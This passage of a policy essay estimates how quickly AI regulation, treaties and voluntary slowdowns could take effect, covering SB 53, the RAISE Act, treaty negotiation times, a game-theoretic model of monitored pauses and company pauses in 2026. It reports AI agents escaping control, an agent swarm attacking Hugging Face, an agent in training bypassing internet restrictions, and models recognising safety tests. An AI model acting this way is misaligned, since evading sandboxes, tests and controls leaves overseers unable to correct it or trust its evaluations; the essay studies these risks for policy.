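Developers can change their conduct before anyone fines them. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company also had its reputation and possible lawsuits to consider, so the promise is poor evidence that AI safety laws work. It is also hard to credit SB 53 with companies' safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted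 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before California required any. A law that requires companies to continue an existing practice has a very short implementation lag but may have little effect.

### Whether the rules lower the risk

Most of the American rules require transparency. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model before they release it. These disclosures can help outsiders spot a danger, but a developer who describes a dangerous model may still be free to release it.

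SB 53 goes a little further, because a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*). This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because OpenAI had made a specific commitment. A vaguer framework would have reduced OpenAI's legal risk without making the public safer.

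The duty to report incidents also has gaps. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a loss of control that results in death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fit neither description. Better reporting would help, because AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

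Audits address a different weakness, that a developer's public account may be wrong. Illinois will require independent audits of companies' compliance with its law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also included third-party audits, but Wiener left them out of SB 53. He has predicted that they could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

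An auditor can catch a company that skips a promised test, but confirming that the company followed a weak safety plan doesn't make the plan adequate. Auditors who rely on tests of the model may also miss a dangerous ability before release, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Powers to stop a model could lower the risk most, because officials could act on what the disclosures and audits reveal. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but a developer in California could still train it and use it internally, so this power would do little about a model that escapes during training. Bonta has asked a court to order OpenAI to make its testing and development safe. If he wins, the order would cover work inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would go further by creating a power to suspend development, but Congress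 has not passed it. These powers would lower the risk only if officials learned of a danger early enough and were willing to act.

### What RAND's experts expected to help

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, covers a wider range of measures. It reports an online Delphi study from January and February 2025, in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers reasons to reduce catastrophic risk. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions over several rounds, three in this case, and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded.

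The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories. They rated most as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more doubtful about feasibility between the first round and the last. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do certain things as the least. They thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest action by states and companies, including legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

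The study is better evidence of how 24 experts saw the politics in early 2025 than of how much each measure would reduce risk once in force. The experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a strict rule could score badly because they doubted that anyone would adopt it. They answered as Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order. This was before the attack on Hugging Face and the 2026 election, and before Illinois made audits mandatory.

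### Can weak rules help?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doesn't think weak regulation can do much about extinction risk directly. Mandatory testing has a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, and limits on chip exports may slow other countries and ease the pressure to race.

He sees more value in what weak rules make possible later. A government cannot enforce a ban unless it knows who can build the most advanced systems, so monitoring has to come first. Published tests and protection for whistleblowers also make it more likely that people learn about frightening behaviour in time to respond. In the estimate, such rules might make the trigger, *T*, come earlier even if they hardly lower the risk themselves.

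A weak law might also get politicians used to regulating AI and make a stronger one easier to pass. Dickens is unsure about this. He found cases where strong rules followed weak ones and cases where they didn't. Where strong rules did follow, a shift in public attitudes could have caused both. The most rigorous evidence he found was a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of experiments on whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one. The results were mixed, and some pointed the other way.

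Weak rules can do harm too. Politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in a stronger law. Campaigners who work on a modest bill also have less time for a better one. How much this matters depends on the case. Dickens notes that a group working mainly for strong rules loses almost nothing by issuing a statement in support of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which were not competing with stronger bills. He also counts slower technological progress as a real harm, but thinks reducing the risk of extinction justifies it. Given companies' record, he finds it hard to believe their objection that rules may get in the way of their own more sensible precautions.

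Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong rules much better, though he says his arguments are far from decisive. His case for weak rules also depends on having time to build on them. Monitoring that New York starts in 2027 could support a strict federal law in 2029, but it would help much less if AI passed the point of no return in 2028.

### Rules that go out of date before they apply

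Even a well-enforced law can miss dangerous models if it defines them by an outdated measure. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

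A common approximation shows what the figure leaves out. Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations to produce an answer ≈ 2 × *N* × tokens generated

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the American threshold. If the model writes 1,000 tokens to answer a hard question, it uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the developer lets it reason for a million tokens first, it uses 1,000 times as many and may solve problems it previously could not. The training figure stays the same, so the model remains below the threshold even if it can now do more.

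Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of models' improvement comes after initial training. Some of it comes from refining a model for particular tasks. New York's law counts this refinement because its calculation includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Developers also learn to get the same capability from less training. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its duties start in January 2027. If the training needed falls to a third each year, then over those 18 or so months the amount needed to match a model that had just reached the threshold would fall more than fivefold, to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could then build an equally dangerous model that the law does not cover.

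The largest developers are probably still covered for now, because they spend far more on training than they used to. The gap is more serious for smaller developers who catch up cheaply. A company with annual revenue of $500 million or less also does not have to publish a safety framework in either state, however capable its model is.

Officials can sometimes change which models a rule covers without waiting for legislators. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. California's method is slower because the legislature has to pass another bill to change the law's definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review those definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

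## How long an international agreement takes and how long it can hold

A country can regulate every AI developer within its borders and still suffer a catastrophe that begins abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds three common reasons for an international agreement. AI can do harm across borders, competing governments may neglect safety, and checking compliance will probably require cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

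How much regulation depends on an international agreement varies with the risk. A national law that makes developers withhold dangerous biological advice does some good even if other countries have no such law, because fewer models will give that advice. National law does much less about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, argues that a superintelligence built anywhere on Earth would threaten people everywhere (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). If he is right, a ban in one country only changes who builds it, and effective regulation also has to wait for an international agreement.

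### What the proposed treaties would require

Most proposals would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues list range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the highest matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a single threshold, above which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development.

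A threshold in a treaty, like those in national laws, can go out of date, perhaps while diplomats are still negotiating. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, four years of talks would leave the threshold about 80 times too high. Under one proposal, governments would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the figure.

Scher and his colleagues have drafted a stricter treaty with 16 articles. It would ban large training runs and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Governments would move their AI chips into facilities that the agency could monitor. Scher thinks inspectors could track new chips fairly easily because he estimates that about three factories make nearly all of the main component. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity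 as a town, but small groups of chips are much harder to find. The draft would also ban AI research, and Scher concedes that verifying this ban is one of the treaty's weak points.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. Chips could report their own workloads, but a government that owns the chips might tamper with them. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run models for users but the groups could not train a large model together. This would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work a data centre had declared and compare the results. Scher describes all of this as early-stage research, so the time needed to reach an agreement depends on technical progress as well as diplomacy.

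He points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that governments can control dangerous technologies, though he doesn't claim AI would be as easy to control. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and expect to make a lot of money from it.

### Guest's estimate of the negotiating time

In 2023 Oliver Guest, who coined the term "risk awareness moment", estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for AI training runs. The agreement, which he called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards), would limit training runs that might produce AI beyond human control and would require intrusive checks. Guest thought it impossible until policy elites, and probably the public, in at least one of the two countries had reached a risk awareness moment. One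 country might be enough, because its government could offer the other something in return for joining.

He began with five reference classes and gave each a weight according to how relevant he thought it was.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
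| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is:

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

The safeguards agreements account for 1.9 of those 4.5 years, but they are a poor comparison for an AI agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they are not building any. Guest counted from the date a country joined that treaty to the date its safeguards agreement came into force, so this class includes time after signature that most of the others leave out. Many of these countries also had no reason to hurry. If this class is removed and the other weights are scaled up to compensate, the average falls to 3.3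 years.

Guest then adjusted the average for what he expected to be different about AI. His main adjustment shortened the estimate, because he expected negotiators who believed a catastrophe was coming to work faster than most of the diplomats in his data. He kept this adjustment modest because even frightened governments might wait to learn which safety measures work best before committing. His final estimate was about four years from the risk awareness moments to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. This period includes the months before formal talks begin, which the reference classes exclude.

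He expected little delay after signature. He gave a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or mostly followed informally, since governments frightened enough to sign would want protection at once. He thought two more months of work might move the figure anywhere between 40% and 80%. If there was a long delay, he expected the cause to be distrust that made countries insist on complicated checks.

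These durations apply only if the governments negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, assuming that both countries had reached their risk awareness moments and that campaigners pushed hard for an agreement. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. He looked for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none, so both numbers are his own judgement. The reference classes can't be used to estimate them because they contain only agreements that countries reached.

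The probability of an agreement in time also depends on the window between the risk awareness moment and the point of no return or a catastrophe:

P(in time, after the moment) = P(serious talks) × P(time to signature + time to take effect < window)

Guest did not estimate the window, but he imagined the length of negotiations as following a roughly lognormal distribution, with a long tail of slow outcomes. If the median is four years, serious talks have about a 5% chance of producing a signed agreement within two years and a 25% chance within three. If both countries began serious talks in January 2027, the median signing date would be January 2031. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher more than three years before that.

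### What past treaties suggest

Guest's durations mostly end at signature, but a signed treaty may wait years for enough countries to ratify it.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test-Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | From July 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | From mid-1997 |
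| Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | None on site |

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer than Guest's averages. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on it in 1980, about 13 years before countries signed it. It then took another four years and three months to enter into force, because 65 countries had to ratify it first. Countries signed the Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty less than three years after negotiations began. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it.

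The Partial Test-Ban Treaty is the best evidence that fear speeds up negotiations. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought their countries close to nuclear war, and less than ten months later they signed the treaty. They finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which would have required inspections the two sides could not agree on. An AI agreement that leaves out whatever is hard to verify might also be quick, but developers could continue the work it left out.

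The two treaties that took effect within six months needed ratification by only two or three governments. An agreement like CHARTS between the United States and China would also need few ratifications, so Guest's 70% is reasonable for it but too optimistic for a worldwide treaty like Scher's. If negotiators signed a worldwide treaty in January 2031 and it took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force, it would become binding in spring 2035.

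Countries can set up a verification body much faster than they can get inspectors to a site. They created a preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty in November 1996, eight weeks after the first signatures. It has since built a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions remotely, but it still cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site because the treaty is not in force. The chemical weapons treaty's preparatory commission, set up in 1993, hired and trained inspectors while countries were ratifying the treaty, so they could start work within weeks of it taking effect.

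An international AI agency could therefore have a headquarters and a staff years before anyone let it inspect a data centre. Announcing the agency would not bring the regulation date closer unless countries also let it inspect or otherwise monitor them. An agreement could still reduce the risk before it takes effect. Nearly every country refrained from nuclear tests for decades after 1996, even though the test-ban treaty was not in force. This is what Guest meant by an agreement that countries informally follow. Governments could detect a large nuclear explosion without an inspector, but a secret training run would be much harder to detect.

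A less formal agreement could avoid some of the delay. Guest thought there was at least a 40% chance that an AI agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but a president can make some agreements without that vote. However, the next president can abandon such an agreement more easily.

### Why a pause may become harder to keep

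The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years before the United States withdrew in 2019. An agreement to pause AI might not last nearly as long, according to a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan starts from Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. In that plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan asks whether each country could respond in time if the other secretly resumed development.

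The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It advances quickly at first by learning from the leader's work, then slows as it gets closer and has less to learn. In Gan's main example, both countries agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap stays the same.

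Meanwhile, both countries keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 has twice its initial capacity, and one that starts in month 24 has four times as much. The time it needs to catch the leader falls from 12 months to 8.6 and then to 5.7. It falls by less than half each year because extra chips don't make the follower learn any faster from the leader.

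The leader has until the follower catches up to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. The shorter this catch-up time, the faster inspectors have to find violations to deter the follower.

Gan works out how much monitoring is needed by giving each outcome a value. For either country, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, racing is worth 1.0, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. Waiting while the other country cheats is worth 0.6, so a country that discovers cheating will prefer to restart the race, which leaves the cheat with 1.0.

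Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would find a violation, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

which simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. When the window is half as long, inspectors have to work at twice the rate.

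But inspections cost money, and neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, so the most that either will accept is *m* = 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation is what he calls supportable when this is enough to deter cheating, which requires

*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

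Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time starts well above it and drops to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

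By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would get less from the agreement than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so both would rather leave than pay for the inspections.

If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford twice as much of it, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and cooperation would be supportable through month 31.8. Cooperation might still hold after that, but the calculation no longer applies, because the time left in the 36-month pause would be shorter than the follower's catch-up time and the pause would end before a cheat could overtake the leader. If monitoring cost twice as much, the critical window would be 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available at the start, and the countries would never agree to pause.

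A leader that needed two months to respond by restarting its programme could rely on the agreement only through month 10.9. Rivals that are closer together have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost.

### How much weight the dates can bear

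Gan describes his numbers as an illustrative scenario. He took several from the AI Futures Project's judgements and assumed others, and he says he had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and strategic control. The game assumes that a pause leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe and a full race 40%. When he replaces these with the risks from his simulation, 2.3% and 80%, racing looks so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. Cooperation is then supportable only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. If he instead assumes that AI is less dangerous, so that a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement is worth so little that it stops being supportable after month 0.1.

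Gan's model therefore supports the claim that the time to respond to cheating can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same, but month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking response time follows from the growth in computing power and does not depend on the values Gan chose. It matters only if being overtaken does lasting damage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a military advantage.

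Even an agreement that could be sustained would not be very secure. At the start of the pause, Gan's minimum level of monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the consequences as he assumes, but a reckless one could cheat anyway, with a 68% chance of success. Racing also remains a stable outcome in the model, so the two countries might never cooperate even when both would gain.

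Negotiators could try to make the agreement hold for longer. Gan calculates that if it also required both countries to do the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more to each and could be sustained through month 25.5. A limit on the number of chips would address the cause more directly, because in his equations the window shrinks only because research capacity grows. If neither country could add capacity, the window would stay at 12 months. Governments would then have to check chip production as well as training, which is one reason to track new chips as Scher proposes. Plan A's five-year pause would be over three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so it would probably need several of these measures.

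### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China started a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, but they have not agreed to limit its development. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The two governments' official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In both, the governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

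Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined what the United States wanted from the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the US aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. These measures could reduce risk, and shared testing methods might make a later agreement easier to verify, but none of them would stop either country from training a more dangerous model.

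In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel two months after the leaders agreed to create it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance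 (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Guest had suggested that countries could build trust by making and keeping smaller promises about military AI, but that works only if each side can see that the other is keeping its promise.

Guest counts the four years from a risk awareness moment, which the United States does not seem to have reached, so they have probably not begun. The US government opposes any international regulation and is not yet negotiating limits on training. That could change quickly after another incident, and Trump and Xi meet often enough to respond. Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

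## How much time a slowdown could buy

A slowdown by AI companies could also let regulation arrive in time. If it delays the capability date by *D* months, rules arrive in time when *T* + *L* + *I* is less than the time originally left plus *D*. One country can slow its own companies without a treaty, and several proposals published in 2026 describe how.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks for "an extra year or two", mainly for safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way. He believes the extra time could now greatly reduce the risk because researchers can learn far more from current models. He also fears that in six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire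 internet.

Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek worldwide coordination. On 30 November he proposed a US law that would include a speed limit, but he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

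### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers the US government four options.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Companies could still stockpile training data and find more efficient ways to run their models, so the project regards a pause as a stopgap.

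Compute floors would let some research continue. In the project's example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the results of its safety work and most of the code. If it used the safety share to improve its models, its rivals would therefore benefit too.

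The third option restricts which models can help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The effect is small while AI contributes little to research, but grows large once AI does most of it. The restriction also delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor.

The last option is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and a company could advance as fast as it liked while it stayed below the limit. The project considered this the best option if governments could do it well. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company. The group has since argued that a system like this is, for now, the wrong way to slow AI.

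A ceiling of 1% a month is also very loose. If three companies each ran that risk for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 60%. The project itself notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

### How long the delay would be

Companies keep adding chips, so cutting the share of computing power that goes to research delays AI by less than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, again assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root. At full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. If the share is *x* instead, the length of the takeoff period, *t*, satisfies

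2^(*t*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

| Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 months | None |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 15.1 months |

The AI Futures Project's compute floors leave 5% of compute for capability research. The project assumes the safety work would also produce capability insights worth another 5%, so by Gan's formula the floors would gain about ten months.

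Short limits on which models can do research would delay AI progress less. Amodei's speed limit would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

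### The lead over China

If China does not slow down too, the United States can slow down only until China catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches similar figures. It cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail by about seven months at public release, and adds two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should put them 13 months ahead. Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on another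 model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could no longer follow American work.

Other measures suggest a smaller lead. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University concluded in its 2026 AI Index that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

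The lead also changes with each release. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press article *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lead, but nobody can measure it precisely enough to plan a slowdown to the month.

If China would need a year to catch up, Amodei's first extra year would use up the whole lead. A second year would require China to slow down too, or the United States to widen its lead first. Amodei accepts this limit and wants tighter controls on chip exports. But *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s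 AI runs on American chips*). That reasoning would rule out a slowdown at almost any lead.

A slowdown might shrink the American lead less than Sacks fears. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have fewer new ideas to copy, and that American companies could give up much of their computing power and lose proportionally less progress. The AI Futures Project adds that China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it, because American companies have weak security. If they improved their security while going more slowly, their lead might even grow.

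A year is short compared with the time legislation takes. California needed 359 days from the introduction of SB 53 to the start of its duties, which would just fit. New York will have taken 667 days with the RAISE Act, and the EU took 1,929 days before it could fine developers of general-purpose models. Guest's estimate for an agreement between the United States and China is four years. A year's delay could therefore be enough for a law that is already close to passing, but it is unlikely to give Congress time to start from nothing.

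### What safety research could do with the time

A risk ceiling has to keep AI safe enough without delaying it so long that a rival takes the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government can promise both only if safety research is productive enough.

Gan starts with the AI Futures Project's example, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and a rival needs another 12 months to catch up, so development may take 30 months. He caps the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve that rate about 5.8 times to meet the cap.

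In Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company spends all its computing power on safety. If *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to that scenario, then

minimum time for safety research = 17.2 / *a* months

At what Gan calls the fitted productivity (*a* = 1), the work takes at least 17.2 months, so it can fit within the 30 allowed. If research is half as productive, it takes at least 34.4 months, and the government must break one of its promises however it arranges the work. The lowest productivity that could meet the 30-month limit is 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

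Even a productivity of 0.57 is too low in practice, because it leaves no computing power for building the next model. Gan works out a feasible plan in which the company puts everything into safety for 12 months. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and the fitted productivity. Customers would get no service for the whole 30 months, which companies would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

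These numbers are based on judgments about scenarios. The AI Futures Project chose the 75% as an example. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, the project's figure for a well-run risk ceiling. The result is therefore not evidence that a year of research would make AI that much safer. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

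The model helps explain why Amodei and Lifland disagree. Amodei thinks today's models make safety research productive enough that a year or two would matter greatly. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and thinks very low risk would take many years of slowdown. If productivity were a tenth of Gan's fitted value, the minimum would be 172 months, or more than 14 years. No estimate of the American lead is close to that long, which is why Lifland wants an international agreement.

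The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, and early safety research helps protect against all of it. From about month 16, pausing with the usual amount of safety research adds more risk than it removes, because a dangerous model is already running and little development remains for the research to make safer.

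That result depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge were lost by the end of takeoff and stronger models made safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be about month nine. Waiting until then would lower the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

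Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026 without a law requiring it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

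OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its latest models only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the interruption to new models was short.

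Anthropic's pauses were narrower. The company wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November, Amodei committed the company to trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses new models for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping up the waiting period throughout takeoff would delay the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks. He estimates that postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

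A few weeks were not enough to establish whether OpenAI's Astra model was safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that the model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A company that waits longer risks losing customers and staff to its rivals.

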